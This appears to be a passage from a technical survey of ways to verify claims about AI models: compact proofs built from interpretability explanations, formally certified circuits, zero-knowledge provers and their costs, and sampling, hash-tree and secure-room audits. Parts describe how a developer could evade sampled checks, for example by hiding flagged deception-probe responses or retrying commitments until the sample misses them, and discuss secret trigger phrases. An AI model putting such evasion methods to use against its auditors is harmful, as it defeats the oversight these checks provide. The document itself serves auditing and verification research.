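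Developers can therefore prove claims about a named dictionary, circuit or search procedure on named texts, as long as the calculation is feasible. If a claim refers to any feature, explanation or circuit, or to every possible input, they need to either find a mathematical bound that covers all the possibilities or narrow the claim.

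## Claims that must hold for every input

The proofs described so far concern measurements on particular texts, and drawing fresh prompts adds a statistical bound on the overall rate. Neither rules out a rare prompt, such as a secret trigger phrase, that makes the model behave quite differently. To rule one out, the developer would have to prove a claim about every prompt in a stated domain.

The developer cannot test a language model on every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. The developer instead needs a certificate, which is a feasible calculation whose result implies that the claim holds for every input.

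A linear probe with direction $(2,-1)$ gives a reading of $-1$ on the activation vector $(1,3)$. If each activation may shift by up to 0.1, a single calculation bounds the reading for all of the infinitely many possible vectors. The reading shifts by at most $0.1\cdot(2+1)=0.3$, so it stays at or below $-0.7$.

A certificate for a model is a calculation on its weights, so a zero-knowledge proof can cover it like any other calculation. Someone first publishes a proof that the calculation gives a valid bound for any model with a given architecture. The developer then proves that the calculation returned a particular bound, say 95%, on its committed weights. The certificate makes the claim hold for every input. The zero-knowledge proof hides the weights, but it cannot make up for a missing certificate.

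### How an explanation shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied how little computation they needed to prove a lower bound on the accuracy of transformers small enough to understand. Each model has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights, and has to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Because there are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, they could also test the models on every one, and the 151 trained models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

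Their explanation of the models is that the head gives each number n about 3.4 times as much attention as n − 1, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. On the input 7, 49, 50, 20, the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest.

The first saving is possible because the head's output is a weighted average. If an input has two different smaller numbers, replacing either one with the other gives two simpler inputs, and the original cannot do worse than the worse of these. Gross and colleagues prove that it is enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This cuts the cases from the order of $64^4$ to the order of $64^3$, and reusing intermediate results saves much more computation. The proof gives up some accuracy because it counts an input as wrong if any of the simpler inputs checked in its place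 fails.

Shorter proofs have to use more of the explanation. They treat all sufficiently small numbers alike, for example, and assume the worst about them.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the fuller explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

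The gap between the last two rows comes from moving terms between parts of the model before bounding them. Suppose two parts contribute $-y$ and $y+z$ to a score, where $y$ is 0 or 10 and $z$ is 0 or 1. The lowest possible total is 0. Bounding each part separately gives $-10$, because it lets $y$ be 10 in the first part and 0 in the second. For each $y$, the second part averages $y+0.5$. Moving that average into the first part makes the separate lower bounds $0.5$ and $-0.5$, which add up to the correct 0. This only helps if one knows which parts depend on which variables.

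Explanations that fit a model better also gave tighter bounds for the same amount of computation. A wrong explanation only loosens the bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the bound to be valid whatever explanation is used to calculate it. This suits an audit well, since a developer with a false explanation of its model could only prove a weaker result.

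### Errors that might add up

The part that the explanation leaves out looks like random noise and has little effect in practice. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one direction in that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. But multiplying the matrices out takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. When Gross and colleagues instead approximated each matrix separately, they assumed that the approximation errors combined in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

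A thousand errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 10, and a proof has to allow for that worst case unless it can show why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why they do.

This is harder for deeper networks. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, an interview with Filan, Gross said that multiplying out the matrices is feasible even in large networks. But when there are non-linear functions between the matrices, one has to consider all the ways those functions might interact, which can take as much computation as running every input. He described attempts to retrain networks to shrink the noise, and was open to sampling the noisy parts at random, which would give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a strict one. He had not met any obstacle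 that seemed fundamental.

The project began as a way to get proofs about models, but by then it had become mainly a way to grade explanations by how short a proof and how tight a bound they allow. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents it as a grading method.

### Networks with non-linear layers

The models that pick the largest number contain no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that perform much of a language model's computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines a 512-neuron MLP layer in a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described this layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs.

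Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. For inputs $a$ and $b$ and a possible answer $c$, the integral equals $\tfrac23\cos(k(a+b-c))$, where $k$ is one of a few frequencies. This is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. Standard estimates for approximating an integral by rectangles then bound the layer's error in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the model on all 3,481 inputs. The bound is modestly informative, in that it keeps the relative error below 100%.

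Wu and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. Their calculation ran three times faster than trying every input and proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier groups had published rival explanations of how such networks work, but neither explanation alone led to a non-trivial bound on accuracy. This is a more specific criticism than interpretability researchers can usually make of each other's work.

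Gross outlined to Filan how proofs might be extended to larger models with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would first treat the crosscoder's description as if it were the model, then bound how far the two can differ. If the features barely interact, checking them in pairs is enough, which takes roughly one model run per pair. A dictionary of 32,768 features, the size used for Llama 3.1 8B in the previous section, would require several hundred million runs. The proof would also cover only a fixed dataset, not every possible text.

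### Circuits that hold across a region

Researchers normally test a circuit on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a neural-network verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. They join the full network and the candidate circuit into one network and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in that region. Starting from the full network, they remove one component at a time and keep each removal only if the verifier confirms that the difference stays within the tolerance.

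They certify two properties:

- The circuit agrees with the network, within the tolerance, on three chosen images and on every image whose pixels differ from one of them by at most a small amount. Everything outside the circuit stays at zero.
- On the chosen images themselves, the circuit still agrees when everything outside it takes any values that the network could produce from nearby images.

For the first property, they compared certified circuits with circuits found by testing only the chosen images:

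| Task | Components in the network | Circuit from testing | Share that holds across the region | Certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

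Most circuits that passed the ordinary test failed on some inputs very close to the images used to find them, and adding a few components fixed this. But the regions tested around those images were tiny. For the digit images, each pixel could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed 0.05, the certified circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons, which is nearly the whole network and therefore explains very little. Their largest network has about 270,000 weights.

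Hadad and colleagues also partly address the problem of ruling out other circuits. Suppose that removing component A breaks the behaviour, and so does removing B and C together, or D and E together. Any working circuit must then contain A, at least one of B and C, and at least one of D and E, so it needs at least three components. This argument requires that adding components never breaks a working circuit, and they give conditions under which this is true. Some of the circuits they found for the digits matched the lower bound and were therefore as small as possible, though another circuit of the same size could work equally well.

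### A circuit rebuilt so that a solver can check it

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, works with language tasks and a solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or returns a counterexample. In the main task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. Somani checks four properties of a circuit:

- It makes the same choice as a simple reference program on every listed input.
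- Its choice does not depend on irrelevant content.
- Each connection in it matters for at least one input.
- Its choice survives any small change to the final activations.

The last property covers infinitely many cases, but the arithmetic from the probe example above handles them all. If the correct mark's score exceeds the other's by $m$, and $u$ is the difference between the directions the model uses to compute the two scores, then changing each activation by up to $\epsilon$ cannot reverse the choice as long as $m>\epsilon\sum_i|u_i|$.

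In a transformer with about 8,000 weights, Somani verified all four properties directly for 128 inputs in each of two tasks. Circuits found in a trained model the size of GPT-2, with around 124 million weights, kept failing on a few new prompts. A circuit for quotation marks got 511 of 512 prompts right. For a similar task with brackets, a circuit was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

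So Somani rebuilt the model by training it with simpler attention and neuron functions, removing its normalisation steps, replacing attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusting only the weights that read out those programs' results. The final circuit has three connections and passes all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

The guarantee applies only to this altered model, on these prompts, for the choice between two tokens. Somani states this limit and keeps a counterexample from outside the list. One could check most of the four properties by running the 1,280 prompts and comparing the results. The circuit is also not the only reason the model gets quotation marks right. The full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts when both of the originally installed program heads were switched off, so an auditor would be mistaken to read "verified circuit"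 as "the mechanism behind this behaviour".

### Hiding the system behind a certificate

None of this work hides the model. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does hide the system it certifies, but tests it on ordinary protocols rather than neural networks. Model checking is a method for proving that a system meets a specification in every possible run, including runs that never end.

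One specification is that a program setting up a network connection never waits forever. The certificate is a ranking function, which assigns a whole number to each state of the program. If every step taken while waiting lowers the number, and the number can't go below zero, the waiting has to stop.

Suppose a system has three waiting states, ranked 3, 2 and 1, and a finished state ranked 0, and every step from a waiting state must lower the rank. Of the 16 conceivable steps between states, six would break this rule: staying in any of the waiting states, or moving from rank 2 to 3, from 1 to 2 or from 1 to 3. The developer commits to a polynomial that equals 1 for each step the secret system can take and 0 for every other step, then proves that the polynomial is 0 at all six forbidden steps. The verifier learns that the system can't take any of those six steps, but not which of the other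 ten it can take.

This approach has to list every conceivable step, so it works only up to a few thousand states. For larger systems, Berrang and colleagues require the system's rules to be linear inequalities and prove that no step can satisfy both those rules and the conditions for a violation. Linear inequalities that contradict each other always have a short certificate, a set of multipliers with which they add up to an impossible inequality. For instance, adding $x\le 2$ and $-x\le -3$ gives $0\le -1$. The developer keeps the multipliers secret and proves that they produce such a contradiction.

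They tested both methods on the connection protocol, on DHCP (which assigns network addresses) and on a scheduler that lets several processes take turns. The largest DHCP model had about 2 million states and took 25 minutes to prove and 3 minutes to check. The second method is limited by the number of separate conditions, not the number of states. A scheduler with five processes has only about 1,200 states but produced 38,427 conditions, and the prover ran out of memory.

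The specification and the ranking function stay public, and in the worst case they could reveal the system. Berrang and colleagues leave open how to choose safe ones. A developer might avoid this problem with a compact proof of a neural network. The bound from such a proof is valid for any explanation, so the developer could keep the explanation secret along with the weights and publish only the method of calculation and the bound.

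### The distance to large language models

| Work | What holds throughout the domain | Domain | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | Average accuracy of at least about 95% | 16.8 million inputs | 8,320 weights |
| Yip and colleagues | A bound on one layer's error | 3,481 inputs | 512 neurons |
| Wu and colleagues | Accuracy of at least 95%, for 45% of networks | 14,400 inputs | One hidden layer |
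| Hadad and colleagues | Circuit agrees with the network | Tiny regions around three images | Up to about 270,000 weights |
| Somani | Four properties of a circuit in a rebuilt model | 1,280 prompts | About 124 million weights |
| Berrang and colleagues | The system never gets stuck | All runs of the system | About 2 million states, no neural network |

Llama 3.1 8B has about a million times as many weights as the models that pick the largest number, and 32 layers in which small errors can build up. The only result for a model the size of a real language model covers a list of prompts shorter than the 3,000 in the running example.

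Developers can already prove whole runs of GPT-2, and the 95.3% bound takes about 34 million operations, fewer than GPT-2 needs to process a single token, so the cryptography is not the obstacle to this route. Large models still lack the certificate itself and a precise statement of what it should certify. "A harmful action" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest of four numbers." A deception probe's reading is exactly defined, but the claim that it stays below the threshold on every possible prompt is probably false for any useful probe.

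A developer could still use certificates for small parts of an audit. For instance, the bound from the probe example would show that none of the 3,000 probe decisions would change if rounding moved every activation by up to a stated amount. That would remove one of the doubts about proving results on an integer version of the model, provided the developer can also show that the rounding errors stay within that amount.

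## What proofs cost in 2026

The developer in the running example has to prove thousands of runs of its model to back up its two announcements, so the cost of the audit depends mostly on the cost of proving one run. That cost has fallen fast. In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove a single token from a tiny language model. In November 2026, Anthropic released a prover that proves about 110 tokens a second for a model with 400 billion weights, on one graphics processor (GPU).

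Published figures are hard to compare because they refer to different amounts of work. Some give the time for one layer of a network, others for one forward pass or one token. A forward pass of a 32-layer model over 2,048 tokens takes about 32 times as much work as a single layer and 2,048 times as much as a single token. Most figures come from the teams that built the provers, and outsiders who reran some of the software got slower results.

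### Where the time goes

In a November 2026 study, Xia and colleagues measured six provers and traced much of the overhead to arithmetic. Chip makers design AI hardware to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk, but provers based on elliptic curves need numbers of about 256 bits. A processor that works with 32 bits at a time has to split each of these into eight pieces and multiply every piece of one number by every piece of the other, which takes 64 small multiplications before it computes the remainder. GPUs do most of their AI work in units called tensor cores, which provers did not use until very recently. Some newer proof systems use fields of 31 to 64 bits, which suit the hardware better.

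The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the record of the run, which adds more work. In LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, each layer has 32 attention heads. For a text of 2,048 tokens, each head produces a table of 2,048 by 2,048 scores. That makes 134 million scores per layer, compared with about 200 million weights. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of scores.

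The prover must then commit to this data. Xia and colleagues cite a hash-based scheme that took 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU to commit to about 268 million numbers and prove one claim about them. One of the sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B described earlier contains that many numbers.

### What outsiders measured

Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on a single layer of LLaMA-2 7B, and VeriLoRA, a system for proving fine-tuning, on a whole training step. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, ran zkGPT on GPT-2. In each case, the overhead compares proving with running the same computation on the same machine:

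| Prover | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proving overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | One layer, 1,024 tokens | 33.6 seconds | 341 |
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | One layer, 2,048 tokens | 47.8 seconds | 249 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | One pass, 64 tokens | 147.7 seconds | About 1,560 |
| VeriLoRA | 7 billion weights | One training step, 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 |

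Xia and colleagues' zkLLM figure comes to about 25.5 minutes for all 32 layers of LLaMA-2 7B. Sun and colleagues, who built zkLLM, reported 803 seconds (about 13 minutes) for a model almost twice as large. Xia and colleagues used a different version of the code and a different variant of the GPU, so they don't treat their result as a failed replication. Their version also did less than an audit needs, because it did not tie the proof to the values of the weights. A proof still passed after they changed only the weights.

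The gap is wider for zkGPT. Its reported time of 21.8 seconds is 0.68 seconds per token if the input had 32 tokens, as Xia and colleagues infer, but Sanjaya and colleagues measured 2.3 seconds per token.

DeepProve came closest to its published speed. Its designers reported 64 tokens per minute for Gemma 3 on a 24-core server, and Xia and colleagues measured 57. But DeepProve starts its timer only after running the integer model and recording the intermediate values. On a CPU, those steps took two thirds of the total time for a 512-token text, so including them lowers the speed to about 19 tokens per minute.

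The slowest step differs between provers and can change with the number of tokens. When zkLLM processed 1,024 tokens, opening the commitments took 36% of the time, more than any other step. At 2,048 tokens, computing and recording the intermediate values took 44%, and openings fell to about 26%. In another prover, the sumchecks took 80–85% of the time and the commitments hardly any. Speeding up one step therefore doesn't guarantee a much faster proof. Xia and colleagues mention a system that made sumcheck almost eight times faster but the complete proof at most 1.64 times faster. They also tried four optimizations to zkLLM. Some helped and some hurt, and the total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

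In VeriLoRA, opening the commitments to the fixed weights of a 7-billion-weight model took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. The time to open the commitments to the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds over the same range. Part of the proving time is therefore the same for short and long texts, and a prover in an audit can spread that part over many texts by handling them together.

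### When the proof does not fit in memory

A machine without enough memory cannot produce a proof, however long it runs. Xia and colleagues could not prove a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-weight model on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, but on one with 80 gigabytes the proof took 327 seconds. DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-weight model in every configuration they tried. For Gemma 3, which has only 270 million weights, DeepProve needed 60 gigabytes of the computer's main memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024.

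Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT needed 240 gigabytes for 64 tokens and 532 gigabytes for 256. Using more than 16 processor threads did not make it faster, because the threads were waiting for data.

Their own system, zkComposer, splits the proof into parts. Each part covers a few layers, either for the whole text or for one stretch of it, and neighbouring parts share a commitment to the activations that pass between them. The prover can work on all the parts at once, which made zkComposer up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT on the same hardware, or one after another, which reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1.

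### What the builders report

The next table lists speeds reported by the systems' builders, many of them compiled by Xia and colleagues. Xia and colleagues measured DeepProve's proof size themselves, on Gemma 3. The models, hardware and security levels differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of which system is faster.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Seconds per token | Checking time | Proof size |
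|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU server | 21.8 seconds per pass | 0.68 | – | 101 KB |
| zkComposer | GPT-2 | CPU server | Up to 6.84 times faster than zkGPT | – | – | – |
| NanoZK | One layer as wide as GPT-2's | GPU | 68 seconds per layer (projected) | – | 0.02 seconds for part of a layer | – |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | CPU server | Whole text, 174 tokens per minute | 0.34 | 1–3.7 seconds | 13–18 MB |
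| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | CPU server | Whole text, 86 tokens per minute | 0.70 | 1–3.7 seconds | 13–18 MB |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 803 seconds per pass of 2,048 tokens | 0.39 | – | Under 200 KB |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | One A100 | 131 seconds per pass of 512 tokens, main operations only | 0.26 | Under 0.5 seconds | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | One H100 | 53 tokens per second | 0.019 | 0.16–0.65 seconds | 4.6–8.3 MB |
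| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | One H100 | About 110 tokens per second | 0.009 | 17 seconds | 19 MB |

The NanoZK figure is the weakest. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* explains that the largest complete layer proved with the system had a width of 128, while GPT-2's layers have a width of 768. The 68 seconds are an extrapolation that also assumes faster hardware.

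noze also shows why a bare overhead figure deserves suspicion. *The Cost of Intelligence*, a 2026 cryptography paper, speaks of a blowup of about 1,000 times, but the two timings it gives for a small network are 0.6 and 0.008 seconds, a factor of 75.

### Attestable's claim

Three mathematicians founded the start-up Attestable in 2025. According to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*, it has 15 employees and wants AI companies to use its proofs to show governments and one another that they follow agreed security rules. When it announced its funding in August 2026, it wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible and that it had solved the problem.

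Attestable makes a narrower claim in its technical post, which noze examined. It proved runs of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, although the model can handle 256,000. It rounded the inputs of all matrix products to 8-bit integers and kept the other operations in floating point. It proved 53 tokens per second for one text of 16,000 tokens, and 77 for four texts of 4,000 tokens each.

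Attestable calls these alpha results. It doesn't name its proof system or state how much memory the prover needs, and it has published no security analysis. As of 12 August, it had released nothing that outsiders could use to repeat the measurement. A regulator could not have relied on such a proof, because nobody outside the company could tell whether a prover could forge one.

### FlashProve

Three months later, Anthropic published a comparable result, with code, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). The paper presents FlashProve, a system that proves that committed weights produced a given reply. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model. Part of such a model consists of many alternative blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them, so Maverick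 uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights per token.

Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices. The amount of work depends on the 17 billion weights in use, not on all 400 billion. The prover runs after the model has finished its replies and proves many of them together. It also moves the weights from main memory to the GPU piece by piece, so one GPU with 80 gigabytes is enough.

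Batching greatly increases proving speed. FlashProve proves 17 tokens per second when it handles one request at a time and 111 when it handles 24 together, so it proves 24 times as much text in less than four times the time. This fits what Xia and colleagues found about fixed weights.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, lists the other requirements. The computer needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times when the comparison system is under its heaviest load.

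These overheads are not directly comparable with the 249 to 341 that Xia and colleagues measured for zkLLM. Their baseline was a plain PyTorch program, whereas Anthropic's was vLLM, software for serving models efficiently, on eight GPUs. A faster baseline raises the same prover's measured overhead, so FlashProve's advantage over zkLLM is probably larger than the two sets of figures suggest.

A cruder comparison that doesn't need the baseline is the number of tokens proved per second multiplied by the number of weights each token uses. This is about 33 billion for zkLLM, 1.6 trillion for Attestable (if Gemma 4 31B uses all its weights for every token) and 1.9 trillion for FlashProve. Part of the increase over zkLLM comes from the newer GPU. Attestable's claim is more believable than it was in August because its figure is close to FlashProve's, and both are for the same type of chip.

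Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens when run in batches. Anthropic still describes the work as "intermediate progress", and the prototype accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request.

### The cost of the running example

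The two announcements together take 6,000 runs, half of them with the test direction suppressed. At zkLLM's reported 803 seconds per run, that is

$$\frac{6{,}000\cdot 803}{3{,}600}\approx 1{,}340\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

for a model with 13 billion weights. At FlashProve's speed, 6,000 requests of 1,024 tokens take about 15 GPU-hours for a model with 400 billion. An auditor could then afford a far larger sample, or the control experiments that a careful reader would want:

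| Audit | Runs | GPU-hours at zkLLM's speed (13 billion weights) | GPU-hours at FlashProve's speed (400 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe only, 3,000 prompts | 3,000 | 670 | 8 |
| Both announcements | 6,000 | 1,340 | 15 |
| Both, with five irrelevant directions as controls | 21,000 | 4,700 | 54 |
| Both, with a 1-point margin on the effect of suppression | 276,000 | 62,000 | 710 |

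The last row uses the 138,000 prompts that Hoeffding's inequality requires if the auditor accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled.

These estimates assume that each prompt and its response fit together in one pass, which is 2,048 tokens for zkLLM and 1,024 for FlashProve. They also assume that the developer proves every run in full, even when two runs share their early layers, and that the probe and the suppression add almost nothing to the total. The table leaves out the grader that labels actions as harmful. If the responses stay secret and the grader is a model like Maverick, its 6,000 runs would add about 15 GPU-hours.

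FlashProve is also currently limited to proving that a model produced a reply. For the example, someone would have to extend it to prove a probe's reading or a run with a suppressed direction. Nobody has measured how much computation this would add, though it should be little compared with the run itself.

The most capable closed models may be larger than Maverick. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, zkLLM would need about 100,000 GPU-hours to prove the 6,000 runs of a trillion-weight model. FlashProve would need about 900 if the model used all its weights for every token, or 38 if it used the same share of them as Maverick. No published system has proved a model of that size, and memory could become a problem before time does. But at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, even 100,000 GPU-hours would cost $300,000, which a large AI company could afford.

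Checking the proofs takes less computation than making them, but the amount is no longer negligible. With FlashProve, the 6,000 proofs would take up 113 gigabytes. An auditor with a 24-core machine would need 28 hours to check them one after another, at 17 seconds each, which is longer than one GPU needs to make them. But a single core takes only 21 seconds per proof, so the auditor could check 24 at once and finish in about an hour and a half, if the machine has enough memory.

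Text length is a more serious limit than the number of runs. Many safety tests have the model work through a long task as an agent, with transcripts that can reach tens of thousands of tokens. In a standard design, a transcript 100 times as long as FlashProve's limit would have 10,000 times as many attention scores in every layer, and the prover would have to account for each one. Attestable's 16,000 tokens would cover some of these tests if the company's results hold up. For now, the estimates above apply to short questions and answers.

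### An audit or a proof for every answer

A one-off audit like the one in the running example is affordable. For a model like Maverick, generating the proof would take less than a day on a single GPU, though the software would first have to be extended. A developer could repeat the audit, with fresh prompts, for every new release.

At an overhead of 72 to 94 times, a provider that serves its customers with 1,000 GPUs would need another 72,000 to 94,000 to prove every answer. Each proof would add 19 megabytes to a reply of a few kilobytes and arrive almost four minutes after it, because proving a batch takes that long. Proving a request on its own takes about a minute but uses more than six times as much GPU time per token.

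A minute of GPU time is little to spend on proving an answer that somebody disputes or that decides a loan or a medical treatment. A provider could wait to prove an answer until a customer asks, as South and colleagues proposed.

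## Cheaper checks: sampling, recorded activations and secure hardware

Even with the fastest published prover, proving a run takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as the run itself. A developer can avoid most of that GPU time by proving only a random sample of results, recording the model's activations for spot checks, or running the auditor's code on a chip that certifies what it ran. Each of these methods gives up something a full proof provides.

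### Proving a random sample

Suppose the developer runs the deception probe on all 3,000 responses and commits to a list with one entry per response, containing the text and the probe's reading. The auditor then picks entries at random, and the developer proves only those. If a fraction $f$ of the entries is false, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss them is

$$(1-f)^k.$$

With 1% false entries and 460 checks, this is $0.99^{460}\approx 0.0098$, so the auditor finds at least one false entry with about 99% probability.

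The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list. Precisely measuring the effect of suppressing the test direction takes 138,000 prompts, but 460 checks still give the same protection, so the developer would prove 920 runs instead of 276,000.

But 460 checks will probably miss a single false entry. The chance of finding it is 15% on the list of 3,000 and 0.3% on the list of 138,000. If a developer claims that something never happened in a test, the truth of the claim can depend on one entry, so the developer has to prove every entry.

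The probe's 1% firing rate is a difficult intermediate case. A developer that halved the rate by hiding 30 flagged responses would almost certainly be caught, but one that hid three would have a 61% chance of escaping detection. The auditor would need about 2,350 checks to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those three, and at that point the developer might as well prove all 3,000.

Sampling works only if the developer commits to the list before learning which entries the auditor will pick. The auditor also has to treat a refusal to prove an entry as a false entry, since a cheating developer would refuse to prove exactly those. If the developer instead derives the sample by hashing its own commitment, as in Fiat–Shamir, many more checks are needed, because it can privately try different commitments until the sample misses every false entry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing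 so, the developer would need only about a hundred attempts. With 1,375 checks, the chance per attempt falls to one in a million.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, is an efficient way to open single entries of a long list. The developer hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. This hash, called the root, is the commitment. To open one of 3,000 entries, the developer reveals it along with at most 12 hashes, and anyone can recompute the root from these.

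Sampling could also help check which model customers get. If 1% of a provider's answers came from a cheaper model, proofs for 460 randomly chosen answers would very probably expose the substitution. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one answer in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the provider's GPU time. But the provider could leave the substituted answers off the list from which the sample is drawn, so customers would need receipts to check that the list contains the answers they received.

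### Sampling within a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, apply the same idea to training. They want a developer to be able to prove that it trained a model as declared, for example within a legal limit on computing power. They cite an estimate that existing methods would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Their design avoids most of this by proving small samples:

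1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the training procedure, the data and the initial weights.
2. In every training step, it computes hash-tree roots for six arrays of numbers per layer, including the layer's input and output, and links these roots into a chain.
3. The auditor signs the end of the chain. Only then does anyone open the random number that decides what to check.
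4. For a selected step, the developer reloads the weights it stored at the time and repeats the step. It then proves in zero knowledge that randomly chosen numbers match the chain and follow from the declared procedure.

With 4,605 random checks per array, an error in at least 1% of the entries has only about a $10^{-20}$ chance of going undetected. This is ten times as many checks as in the example above, so that example's chance of missing the error is raised to the tenth power. Errors in fewer entries are still more likely to be missed. The random check of a matrix product described earlier would catch even a single wrong entry, but it needs exact arithmetic, and GPUs round their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore recompute individual entries using the GPU's own rounding rules.

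The developer supplies all the fingerprints, so it could produce a consistent set for a harmless training run while using its GPUs for a different one. To address this, the design adds a device, owned by the auditor, that hashes the traffic between the developer's machines. The repeated step has to reproduce that traffic. Recorded activations in an interpretability audit have the same weakness, since they may come from a run whose output no user received.

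For a model with 405 billion weights and a training budget of $100 million, the estimated extra cost is $2 million to $10 million. Most of it pays for making the GPUs return identical results every time, because otherwise a repeated step would not match the record. The developer would also need 81 terabytes to store the weights from 100 steps.

Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning. If it works, developers could show where their weights came from without proving every training step.

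### Repeating a sample in a sealed room

A sampled run doesn't need a cryptographic proof if the verifier can safely repeat it. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system based on this idea for an agreement between rival states. Devices on a data centre's network cables hash all the traffic, and only the hashes leave the building. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The data centre's owner must then send the original data for those hashes to an isolated room on the site, where each side's computers independently repeat the calculation. A verdict leaves the room only if the two sides' computers agree. Zero-knowledge proofs are a tentative "plan B" that would replace the room if they mature.

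The owner keeps the original data, so the verifier can recheck old runs with new software, and a cheater would have to guess what that software will detect. Cankaya makes this argument about compliance checks in general, and it applies equally to a deception probe invented a year after the model's release, because repeating a run also reproduces its activations.

The design also assumes that a cheater wants to stay hidden. A cheater has no reason to cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain, so a moderate chance of detection may be enough if the penalty is severe. But a hardware fault can also cause a failed check, and a cheater will blame one. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks but doesn't specify the procedure.

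In this arrangement, the verifier's own computers have access to everything, including the weights. Secrecy depends on guards, inspections and one-way cables that stop those computers from sending out anything else. Even a deliberate false alarm can leak one bit of information, so the two sides would need to limit how many false alarms they tolerate. These precautions are a lot for a developer that wants to back up two numbers in a system card, but they may be reasonable for verifying a treaty.

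### Recording SAE features

A provider could also record activations while it serves customers and open parts of the record on request. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Ziyang Liu, uses SAE features for this and aims to catch a provider that advertises one model and serves a cheaper one.

At each token position, the provider runs the activations from a published layer through a public SAE and keeps the 32 strongest features and their strengths. It puts one entry per position into a hash tree, together with hashes of the prompt and the answer, and sends the root with the answer. After receiving the root, the verifier chooses positions at random for the provider to open.

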